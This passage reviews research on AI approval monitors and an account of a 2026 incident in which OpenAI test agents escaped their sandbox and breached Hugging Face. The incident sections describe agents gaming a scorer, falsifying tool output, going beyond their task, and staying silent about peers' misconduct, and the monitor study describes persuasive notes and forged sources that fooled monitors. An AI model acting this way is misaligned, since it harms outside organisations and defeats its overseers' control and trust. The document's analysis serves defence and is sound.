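Zanolini built twelve monitors by pairing each of four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B) with each of the three sources. Each monitor received the user's request, the proposed payment, a note in which the agent justified it, and one source. It compared the payee, account, amount and reference with that source and approved or rejected the payment. Attackers could forge a source or plant misleading text in the source or in the agent's note. They tried either to get a fraudulent payment approved or to get a correct one blocked.

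Zanolini pre-registered the two main runs, fixing the hypotheses and pass marks before querying any model. An attack counted as fooling a monitor if the monitor gave the wrong verdict on at least half of the payments used to test that attack.

The pilot run refuted its main hypothesis, that the monitors would fail like the grid. Attackers fooled some sets of monitors together, and two of those sets included all twelve monitors between them. By the theory, no rule could then be both safe and live. The larger follow-up study was cancelled, as the protocol required after such a result.

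The pilot had listed approved frauds and blocked correct payments together. When Zanolini separated them, the monitors fooled into approving a fraud always shared a source, while those fooled into blocking a correct payment came from all three sources. A monitor that attackers can fool into blocking correct payments is therefore not necessarily one they can fool into approving fraud. Because Zanolini noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, a second run tested it on new payments and new attacks, again under a pre-registered protocol.

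The result for fraud held up. In 99.9% of 3,120 attempted frauds, either no monitor was fooled or all the fooled monitors read the same source. Sharing a model family didn't make two monitors more likely to approve the same fraud.

Part of this follows from the design, because a forged invoice can only mislead monitors that read the invoice. The agent's note is a more informative test, because all twelve monitors read it and a persuasive enough note could have fooled monitors on every source at once. But no note made the monitors it targeted approve more than 8.3% of the frauds used to develop it.

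Notes were much more effective at blocking correct payments. Zanolini tested 38 notes aimed at one or two model families. All 38 made Ministral reject at least half of the correct payments, whichever family they were aimed at. Seventeen did the same to Qwen, nine to Llama and none to Gemma. These counts use rejection rates averaged over each model's three sources. When Zanolini hid the agent's note from the monitors, no such attack made any family block more than 6.7% of correct payments. Anthropic hides its agent's messages from auto mode's approval model for a similar reason.

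### Counting sources

These results suggested a simple rule, which is to pay if the approving monitors have read at least two different sources. Zanolini compared it with other rules on attacks that had not been used to choose the rules' settings:

| Rule | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve monitors approve | 0% | 99.3% |
| At least seven approve (a majority) | 0% | 57.1% |
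| At least five approve | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| Approvers don't fit in one family plus one source | 0% | 20.6% |
| Weighted vote | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| Approvers come from two model families | 31.1% | 4.6% |
| Approvers have read two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The best vote-counting rule was the weighted vote, which gave more weight to monitors that had made fewer mistakes. The two-source rule approved as few frauds as the weighted vote but blocked 6.5 percentage points fewer correct payments (95% interval 3.3 to 9.8). Zanolini had predicted an advantage of at least five points. Nearly all the correct payments in the test carried an attack meant to block them, so the rates describe a company under constant attack rather than one operating normally.

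The rule that required approval from two model families is the most direct test of model diversity, and it did badly. All four families read the forged source, so a thief who forged one document could easily get approval from several of them.

The two-source rule's advantage over voting shrank in harder tests. Zanolini set the rules using data that excluded all the notes aimed at one family, then tested the rules on those notes. The two-source rule still blocked fewer correct payments than voting did, but the gap was below five points in three of the four tests.

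An attacker who knows the rule can also choose the attack that works best against it. Zanolini simulated this by finding which of the 84 attacks worked best against each rule on half of the payments, then testing that attack on the other half. The chosen attack blocked 10% of correct payments under the two-source rule, 60% under the weighted vote and 100% under the majority vote. None of the three rules approved a fraud in this test.

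The few frauds that got past the two-source rule involved a forged source and one mistake by a monitor reading a different source. A stricter version stopped these frauds by requiring, for every source, two approvers that did not read it, but it blocked 13.2% of correct payments, far more than Zanolini had predicted.

The advantage of the two-source rule also depends on the monitors reading the agent's note. If they can't see it, an attacker who forges one source misleads four of the twelve monitors, whether to approve a fraud or to block a good payment. A majority vote would stop both attacks, since a fraud would get four approvals and a good payment would get eight.

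### The attack that left only invoice readers

The study also had a pre-registered worst-case test, and the twelve monitors failed it. With mistakes separated by direction, a safe and live rule exists only if no pair of attacks covers all the monitors. Let M be the set of all monitors, A any set that an attack can fool into approving a fraud, and R any set that an attack can fool into blocking a good payment. The condition is:

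A ∪ R ≠ M, for every A and every R

One note aimed at Gemma made ten of the twelve monitors block a good payment. Only the Qwen and Gemma monitors that read the invoice still approved it. A forged invoice could make the same two monitors approve a fraud while the other ten correctly block it. A company that sees only those two approvals can't tell which has happened, so any rule that allows the good payment also allows the fraud.

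Zanolini had written six notes into the plan to break this condition. None of them did, but another note with a narrower target broke it. Under the pre-registered terms, this made the worst-case result negative, and the paper reports it as negative.

The attacks did less damage in practice than the theory might suggest. The theory counts a monitor as lost if an attack fools it on half of the payments, but a monitor fooled 60% of the time still approves the other 40%, so many payments still have an approver on a second source. The simulated attacker's best option among the 84 attacks against the two-source rule was a different attack, and it still blocked only 10% of correct payments.

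The protocol included a second group with a thirteenth monitor, a rule engine that compares the payment's fields with the supplier file. The engine reads no free text, so a note cannot influence its decision. Under the attack aimed at Gemma, the two invoice readers and the rule engine now approved the payment. They had read two sources, so the two-source rule allowed it. The condition held for every attack Zanolini measured and in every random resample of the data. Without the engine, it had held in only 75% of resamples.

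On average, the rule engine made little difference. The two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments with it and 0.9% without it. The rule engine is mainly useful against the rare attack that misleads nearly every model. The rule for combining verdicts also matters against such an attack, because in an ordinary vote twelve misled models can outvote one rule engine.

A small group of guards may need more than one rule engine. Suppose a company has one model reading the invoice, another reading the portal and a rule engine checking the supplier file. If a note persuades both models to reject a good payment, only the engine will approve it. A forged supplier record could also make the engine approve a fraudulent payment that both models reject. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so the company again can't use them to tell which payment is good.

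Replacing the model on the portal with a second rule engine solves this. After any one forged record or planted note, at least two monitors still give the right answer from different sources. An attacker who can forge records and plant notes at the same time is harder to stop. If the attacker has forged b records and manipulated every model, the company needs 2b + 1 monitors that can't be manipulated this way, each with its own independent record, to keep paying good invoices.

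For one forged record, that requires three rule engines, and the models are then no longer needed. Zanolini concedes this for payments whose sources are all structured records. But an invoice is usually an e-mail and a portal is a web page, so something has to extract the numbers before a rule can compare them.

### Do stronger models change the result?

Zanolini also tested larger models but did not pre-register this part. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon judged 340 cases from the pilot, each reading the three sources in turn. Opus and Astra were wrong only when someone had replaced the data in the source they were reading. Argon made the same mistakes and also blocked one correct payment because of a false security notice. The larger models otherwise resisted persuasion, but forged records fooled them as reliably as they fooled the small models.

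With monitors based on Opus and Astra, a two-source rule and several kinds of vote made no errors, so the test couldn't show which was best. Requiring every monitor to approve a payment blocked 31% of correct payments, because a monitor reading a forged source rejects a payment that doesn't match that source.

Size alone didn't make models resistant to attacks. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is much larger than the other open models in the study, blocked 45% of correct payments when the agent's note contained an attack. When DeepSeek read all three sources, even the two-source rule blocked 34.5% of correct payments, because one note could stop all three monitors from responding.

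Astra and Argon faced attacks that Zanolini had developed against the small models, so the results may understate what a determined attacker could do. Opus also faced attacks written for it, which changed none of 640 verdicts in one round and 11 of 640 in another. All 11 were correct payments that Opus refused because of one odd line in the invoice e-mail.

The line didn't tell Opus to do anything, but it looked like a trace of tampering. In a follow-up test with 40 correct payments, Opus rejected 30% when the e-mail contained that line and none when it contained a neutral one. Astra, Argon and DeepSeek rejected none in either case. Opus's suspicion is reasonable, but an attacker could exploit it to delay payments. If a rule engine approves every correct payment from the supplier file and two monitors each independently refuse 30% of them, the two-source rule still lets 91% through (1 − 0.3²),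 while a rule requiring all three approvals lets through only 49% (0.7²).

### What the payment study leaves out

The study used one artificial task with fictional suppliers, and every payment had a correct answer that the monitors could check against a record. Its results should apply best to similar actions, such as refunds or changes of address, and may not apply to judgements on which competent reviewers disagree. Zanolini cites reports from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that persuasive text can make monitors of coding agents approve harmful work. If that also happened with payments, one persuasive note could get approvals from several sources, and the two-source rule would no longer be safe.

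The wording of the monitors' instructions probably mattered too. Under the original instructions, Llama approved 6 of 20 plain frauds when reading the supplier file, even without an attack. Zanolini then told the monitors to compare the payment field by field, and none of them approved any of the 20. He made this change before the attacks began, so the clean result for fraud was obtained with monitors that had a narrow, well-defined question. A monitor asked whether a payment "seems legitimate" might be easier to persuade.

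Zanolini also assumes that the person requesting the payment is entitled to request it. If a thief takes over a clerk's account and orders a real product from a real supplier, the invoice, the supplier file and the portal will all match, so every monitor will correctly report that the payment is consistent with the records. Preventing this requires a different control, such as a second employee who must confirm the order.

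The low fraud rates apply only to the attacks in the study. One note from the pilot, reused in the second run, fooled a combination of monitors that none of that run's own blocking attacks had. The three Llama monitors still approved from three different sources, so the two-source rule would have made the payment, but the list of sets of monitors that can fail together was clearly incomplete.

### Semantic Quorum Assurance

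Voting can also be made more elaborate. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, propose a panel of models that must approve changes to cloud systems, such as deleting backups or opening a database to the internet. Their software first estimates how much harm a change could do. It then picks two, four or seven reviewers with different base models and different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. Each reviewer's approval counts in proportion to a weight wᵢ, based on its record in that field, and a confidence score cᵢ, which the software corrects using past results. The change goes ahead only if:

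Σ wᵢcᵢ ≥ τ, summed over the reviewers that approve

The threshold τ rises with the possible harm. Reviewers in critical roles can also veto a change, and the software limits how correlated the reviewers' past mistakes may be.

He and Yu tested this on artificial scenarios, 120 of them unsafe, and ran each five times. The panel approved 0.3% of the unsafe changes, or about two of 600 attempts. An agent reviewing its own proposal approved 18.5%, and a set of fixed rules approved 34.7%. The panel blocked 3.1% of safe changes, while the self-reviewing agent blocked 8.7%. A decision typically took between 1.5 and 4 seconds and cost at most about eight cents.

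A panel of the same size in which every reviewer used the same model approved 21% of unsafe changes, slightly more than the single agent. The gap between the two panels suggests that model diversity helps, but part of it may come from better reviewers, because the single-model panel used a compact, fast model while the mixed panel also included two frontier models. Roles seem to matter too, since unsafe approvals rose to 14.8% when He and Yu gave every reviewer a generic role.

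They also simulated increasingly correlated mistakes among the reviewers, and unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% with no correlation to 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5 and 8.4% at full correlation. The simulation shows how the voting rule responds to a given correlation, but not how correlated real reviewers' mistakes are.

The main gap is that He and Yu report no attacks on the reviewers. All reviewers receive the same record of what the agent observed and did, although each may also see a different part of the system's current state. A forged entry in that record could therefore mislead the whole panel. The vetoes may also be a weakness, since a note that persuades one reviewer in a critical role could block a good change. In Zanolini's study, notes of that kind easily misled small models.

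Semantic Quorum Assurance thus has good results for unintentional mistakes, but Zanolini tested voting and model diversity against deliberate attacks and found both inadequate. Nobody has compared Semantic Quorum Assurance with the two-source rule on the same cases. A bank worried mainly about fraud has more reason to rely on Zanolini's results, while a company whose own agents sometimes misunderstand a cloud system might reasonably prefer Semantic Quorum Assurance's panel.

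### When two sources are really one

In a later paper, *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), He and Yu focus on what the reviewers read. They describe panels that approve something wrong even though every member follows the rules. They argue that extra agents help only if they measurably reduce such joint mistakes.

In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) count how many separate faults are needed to mislead enough reviewers to approve a change. If a change needs three approvals out of five, and three reviewers rely on the same out-of-date data, one fault is enough. Adding a sixth or seventh reviewer doesn't help if the threshold stays at three, because the original three can still approve the change. In their model, three copies of one language model that read separate sources can be better protected against bad data than three different models that read the same source.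 He and Yu support this with proofs and simulations. They also prepared a benchmark of 120 tasks, but left testing real models on it to others.

Independent sources can be difficult to count. In *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) list the organisations or systems that an attacker could corrupt to falsify each piece of evidence. They then look for the smallest group of these that would affect every piece of evidence, and use its size as the number of independent sources. For example, a software package may have a build record and a link to its source code, but if both come from GitHub, an attacker who compromises GitHub can forge both, so they count as one source.

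If up to k of N independent sources may be corrupt, a majority vote is guaranteed to pick the correct value only if N is greater than 2k. When one of two sources is forged, the company sees a disagreement and has to ask a person. Adding another genuine source lets the two genuine ones outvote the forged one.

Pandey and colleagues found few independent sources in the two areas they measured. Among 70,966 people and organisations on sanctions lists, about a quarter appeared to rest on two or more independent authorities and about 15% on three or more. These are upper estimates, because some authorities may copy each other in ways the researchers couldn't trace. None of 450 software packages had three independent sources. The researchers also tested their method with five language models acting as payment agents. A planted instruction misled four of them, but the method let no fraudulent payment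 through.

Pandey and colleagues assume that there is usually only one source for a supplier's bank account details. They accept an account only if the company has already approved it and the bank confirms that it belongs to the payee. Zanolini gives the monitors three sources for the account details that are independent by design, but real companies may not have three.

Suppose a thief forges only the e-mail about the 18,400-euro invoice. The monitor reading the e-mail may approve, but those reading the supplier file and the portal will reject the new account, so the two-source rule holds the payment. If the supplier really has changed banks and updated its portal, the e-mail and the portal agree, and the rule allows the payment even though the supplier file is out of date. The account rule would raise a false alarm in this case.

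But suppose the thief controls the supplier's mailbox and uses it to reset the portal password. The thief can then change the account number in the portal too, so that the e-mail and the portal agree on the wrong number. Under the two-source rule the payment goes through, whereas under the account rule it would have been held for a clerk. Pandey and colleagues would count the e-mail and the portal as one source, because whoever controls the mailbox controls both.

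## What the 2026 incidents show

In July 2026, AI agents escaped an OpenAI test environment through a shared dependency, a service for installing software, and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' messages and reasoning. Both reports describe how real guards performed against capable agents that kept looking for ways around them, though neither is an experiment.

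### How the agents got out

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security weaknesses in software. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

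OpenAI kept the agents in sandboxes with no direct internet access. The agents still had to install software packages, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a commercial package service running on OpenAI's own network. Artifactory could fetch material from outside that network, and many of the agents' workloads used the same credential to access Artifactory.

The trouble began in May, during training, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note on Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found the note and started leaving their own. The shared credential let them do this without exploiting a security flaw. Later that month, agents found a flaw in Artifactory that gave them internet access. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym used another flaw to make themselves Artifactory administrators.

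Their traffic overloaded Artifactory on 4 July. OpenAI discovered the compromise the next day, rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the flaws it had identified. It resumed the cyber tests on 7 July. Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet again and soon had a new message board on the rebuilt service.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers by using login credentials they had found exposed on the internet and flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They also downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

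### What failed, and what would repair it

The rule that agents must not reach the internet was clear, and one of the controls enforcing it worked. On 9 July, an agent that had gained control of the machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then made the connection by exploiting Artifactory. A reference monitor must check every access, but here the agents had a second route, through software with undiscovered flaws. OpenAI had blocked the flaws it knew about within two days, but the agents found another after only about a day of renewed testing.

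The shared credential was a configuration weakness that even perfect software would not have fixed. OpenAI had given the agents permission to write where other agents could read. Removing the credential in July did not end this. Wijk and colleagues explain that the agents could create the new message board with the minimal permissions needed to install packages. Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. Giving each run its own package store would have closed this channel.

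OpenAI also had several chances to notice that something was wrong:

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports none |
| 27 June | A conventional monitoring tool detects agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required |
| 5 July | Monitoring raises an alert after Artifactory goes down | OpenAI rebuilds the service and resumes testing two days later |
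| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool detects unusual requests involving accounts and permissions | Responders stop the runs and find the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The monitoring tool correctly raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion. The responders traced the alert to ExploitGym and identified the message board, but they advised letting the run continue, which was a human failure rather than the tool's. The leaders responsible for incident response were also still unaware of the message board, and of what the agents' communication meant, when OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in July.

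OpenAI admits that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a test of hacking skills, a network scan may have looked like part of the exercise. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice given on 27 June or report how many harmless alerts the same staff had handled that month, so it is hard to tell whether the decision was careless or one that most people would have made after a long run of false alarms.

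The alert on 19 July came after agents began attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, not from their attack on Hugging Face. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had used. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) calls OpenAI's monitoring inadequate because the company learned of the breach about a week after it happened.

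Agents can still do damage after a correct alert. The tool raised this one at 12:03 UTC, and agents read 956 stored secrets before responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* points out that these secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. The monitor was therefore not tamperproof, though OpenAI doesn't say whether the agents tried to use the credentials.

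The last failure was the absence of model safeguards. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking, and the agents ran without the system prompts and auto-review feature that its products use. Switching off the classifiers made sense because OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, but a monitor that only watches and alerts people would not have lowered their scores. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of its internal coding agents, but it had focused on those rather than on research workloads.

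No model monitor was watching these agents closely enough to be tested, so the intrusion is not evidence that model monitors fail. It better supports Simon Willison's view that basic security had lapsed. Separate package stores and a decision to stop the run in June would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and neither requires a second AI model.

### OpenAI's tests after the event

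OpenAI later ran auto-review, a safeguard missing during the incident, on recordings from it. OpenAI reported that in these preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording tested.

OpenAI also built a new test of how readily a model working on ExploitGym compromises infrastructure outside its task. This tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's products instead of the short, generic prompts OpenAI uses for research models. OpenAI says the reasoning monitor it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

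Tests of this kind are useful because they can show whether a monitor recognises a known attack. However, OpenAI chose these recordings because they contained an attack, so the tests can show which attacks a monitor misses but reveal very little about false alarms. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for any of these safeguards.

This gap matters especially for the classifiers. OpenAI says they would have flagged the agents' output on ExploitGym as unsafe. But agents on ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so a classifier for dangerous hacking would presumably also flag an agent that did the test as intended. It would have prevented the intrusion by blocking the test, without distinguishing permitted attacks from forbidden ones.

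Hindsight may also have improved the monitors. OpenAI says it used what it learned to get better at finding this behaviour in old recordings. If its live monitor also improved as a result, the same incident is no longer a fair test of that monitor. A recording also can't show what the agents would have done after a block. In July, at least one agent responded to a refusal by finding another route.

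However, a monitor doesn't need a low miss rate to detect an incident this large, provided that someone acts on an early alert. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Wijk and colleagues, so a monitor that missed 90% of them would still have flagged about 70. False alarms could be the harder problem. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor flagged 1% of 30,000 harmless runs, staff would have to find the first real alert among 300 false ones.

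In claiming that its monitor would have paged the security team, OpenAI also assumes that the team would have stopped the run, which its on-call staff did not do in June. OpenAI now applies default-deny to this human decision by expecting paged staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This should prevent a repeat of 27 June, but it makes the unpublished false-alarm rate more important, because every false alarm that staff can't rule out in that time will stop someone's research.

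The 100-fold reduction needs similar care. Suppose that one run in 100 compromises outside infrastructure under the research prompt and one in 10,000 under the production prompt. Over 20,000 independent runs, the expected number of compromises falls from 200 to two. The chance of at least one is still:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ 86%

These rates are hypothetical because OpenAI doesn't publish the real ones. The runs in July also weren't independent. One agent found Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the rest, and over 90% of the agents already established on the message board quickly joined the attack. When agents share what they find, a safeguard that makes each one 100 times less likely to break in may not make a successful intrusion 100 times less likely.

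The comparison is also hard to check from outside because, as Forlini notes, OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents were clearly instructed to use only one specified weakness in the target software. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. One wrote: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A better prompt may make such behaviour much rarer, but it doesn't remove an agent's ability to reach external systems.

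### An AI model reviews the agents

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. That was too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed further agents. OpenAI supplied the computing credits, worth roughly $400,000.

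GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The reviewer was therefore the same model as some of the agents it reviewed, and came from the same developer as all of them.

Wijk and colleagues found that the reviewing agent often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change look like a harmless diagnostic. The reviewing agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second reviewing agent to check, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because the attacking agent had approval from other agents on the message board.

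Anthropic's approval model made similar mistakes about consent, but here the supposed consent came from other agents in the attack.

The reviewing agents also made plainer errors. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took a while to notice some of these mistakes. They caught no reviewer lying, but could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them. They had particular reason to worry because the same model had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was out of bounds, and reading about this might have encouraged it to side with those agents.

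These examples show that an AI reviewer can be too charitable to an AI agent. They don't show that this happened because both came from the same company, since nobody gave the same transcripts to another company's model. Any company's model might adopt a point of view after reading millions of words written from it. The investigators believe that better prompts could partly solve the problem. They also think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no team of people could have covered this material in the time available.

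Some of the AI's work was easier to verify. To check whether they had nearly all the relevant transcripts, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the message board and had an agent search for the action that produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely or certain author for six more. The message board and the transcripts were separate records, so agreement between them was useful evidence.

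There was no comparable check on judgements about motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, because they could already generate the answers and wanted to make their cheating look legitimate. Quotations from the agents' reasoning support this conclusion. So do figures from GPT-5.6 Sol, which classified about 60% of a sample of 100 agents as mainly interested in the scorer and 30% as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, but the investigators had no time to examine this classification closely.

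The agents could also have checked one another, but they rarely did. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did so. One agent declined to join the attack because it was malicious. Another vetoed a proposal to e-mail the owner of a private data set because this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. Nobody had instructed these agents to watch each other, so their failure to report doesn't show how well a dedicated monitor would perform. It does suggest that a company shouldn't expect agents to report other agents unless it gives them that job and a way to do it.

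### Whether the records were accurate

All these investigations depend on the transcripts, which the agents had spent days trying to falsify. The agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI was not running any such check.

The two reports give different impressions of how far the attempts got. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool output in at least 96, or about 7%, of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. In these transcripts, an agent appeared to run a command, but the output shown was not what that command had produced.

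Both statements may be true. If the agent had arranged for a tool to return something false, the log could accurately record that output and still misdescribe what happened on the machine, without anyone having altered it. Alternatively, OpenAI's graders and monitors may read a different record from the one the investigators received. The reports don't resolve this. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it wasn't part of their task.

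The falsified outputs they found were small tests and easy to recognise. They saw no agent successfully edit an earlier part of its transcript before 13 July, when their review period ended. But the 7% is a minimum, because their automated search missed some falsified outputs, including those of the agent that founded the main message board. They also acknowledge that sufficiently skilled tampering might leave no trace in a transcript.

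This affects any monitor that relies on tool results. If an invoice agent could falsify what its payment tool returns, the log might show 18,400 euros going to the supplier's usual account while the money went somewhere else. Even a very capable monitor might never detect this if it read only the agent's log. The company would find out from the bank's statement, which the agent can't write to.

According to OpenAI, the agents were highly explicit in their chains of thought about their attempts at deception. The investigators looked for agents manipulating their own reasoning to fool the scorer and found no evidence of it. This is good evidence that reading the agents' reasoning would have helped in this case. It is less reassuring about future models, which the UK's AI Security Institute expects to be harder to monitor.

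### Tests at other companies

Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models, like OpenAI's, had entered real systems during testing. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, and the earliest breaches dated back to April. A software package that one model had planted ran on 15 systems.

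Unlike a flaw in Artifactory, a misconfigured test can fail even when the software works perfectly. If someone connects the test to the real internet by mistake, the software will enforce the wrong boundary. An agent may then attack a real company without bypassing any guard, and it may have no reliable way to tell that company from a simulated target. Testers can catch this mistake by checking the boundary from inside before the test starts, for instance by having a harmless program try to reach an outside address.

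### Controls that fail separately

OpenAI concludes that every security objective needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" to prevent, detect and limit attacks. It is now isolating risky workloads at two levels, the sandbox and the surrounding network, and adding controls to stop a compromised workload from changing its own network limits. It also plans to add more sensors, traps that reveal an intruder, and tools for quickly stopping a whole class of tests.

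Independence is the hardest requirement to meet. Before the incident, OpenAI already had sandboxes, network restrictions and monitoring. But Artifactory gave agents a way past the network restrictions, a place to share what they learned, and eventually a foothold for attacking the infrastructure around it. Counting the separate faults needed to defeat the system, as He and Yu do for panels of reviewers, would have been more informative than counting its controls, which would have made it look safer than it was.

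A company can apply the same test to its invoice agent. The company might have its own payment check and a daily limit at the bank. If one administrator password can change both, an agent that obtains it can remove both, so they count as one control against that threat.

OpenAI also argues that agents facing several independent controls must get past all of them simultaneously, which is too optimistic if agents can get past one, save what they gained, and start on the next later. The controls then offer much less protection. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in Artifactory's storage, and used it to become administrators again without repeating the original break-in. Defenders therefore need to replace stolen credentials and clear out shared storage after each breach, as well as repair the flaw.

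Case reports are useful for finding dependencies like these, but they can't show how often a guard succeeds. Some of the guards at OpenAI and Hugging Face did work at times. OpenAI's network controls blocked a direct connection, and Hugging Face's systems denied some of the agents' requests for wider access. A scanner at Hugging Face rejected files containing a stolen credential, although the agent then looked for a way to disguise the credential. OpenAI mentions various other failed attempts but doesn't say how many there were, and the METR and Redwood investigation didn't cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were.

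Without the number of attempts, nobody can calculate a miss rate. An incident report could list a control as having failed whether it stopped 99% of attacks or 10%. A guard's successes are also less likely to be reported. If the on-call staff had stopped the run on 27 June, there would probably have been no intrusion at Hugging Face, and few people outside OpenAI would have heard about the alert.
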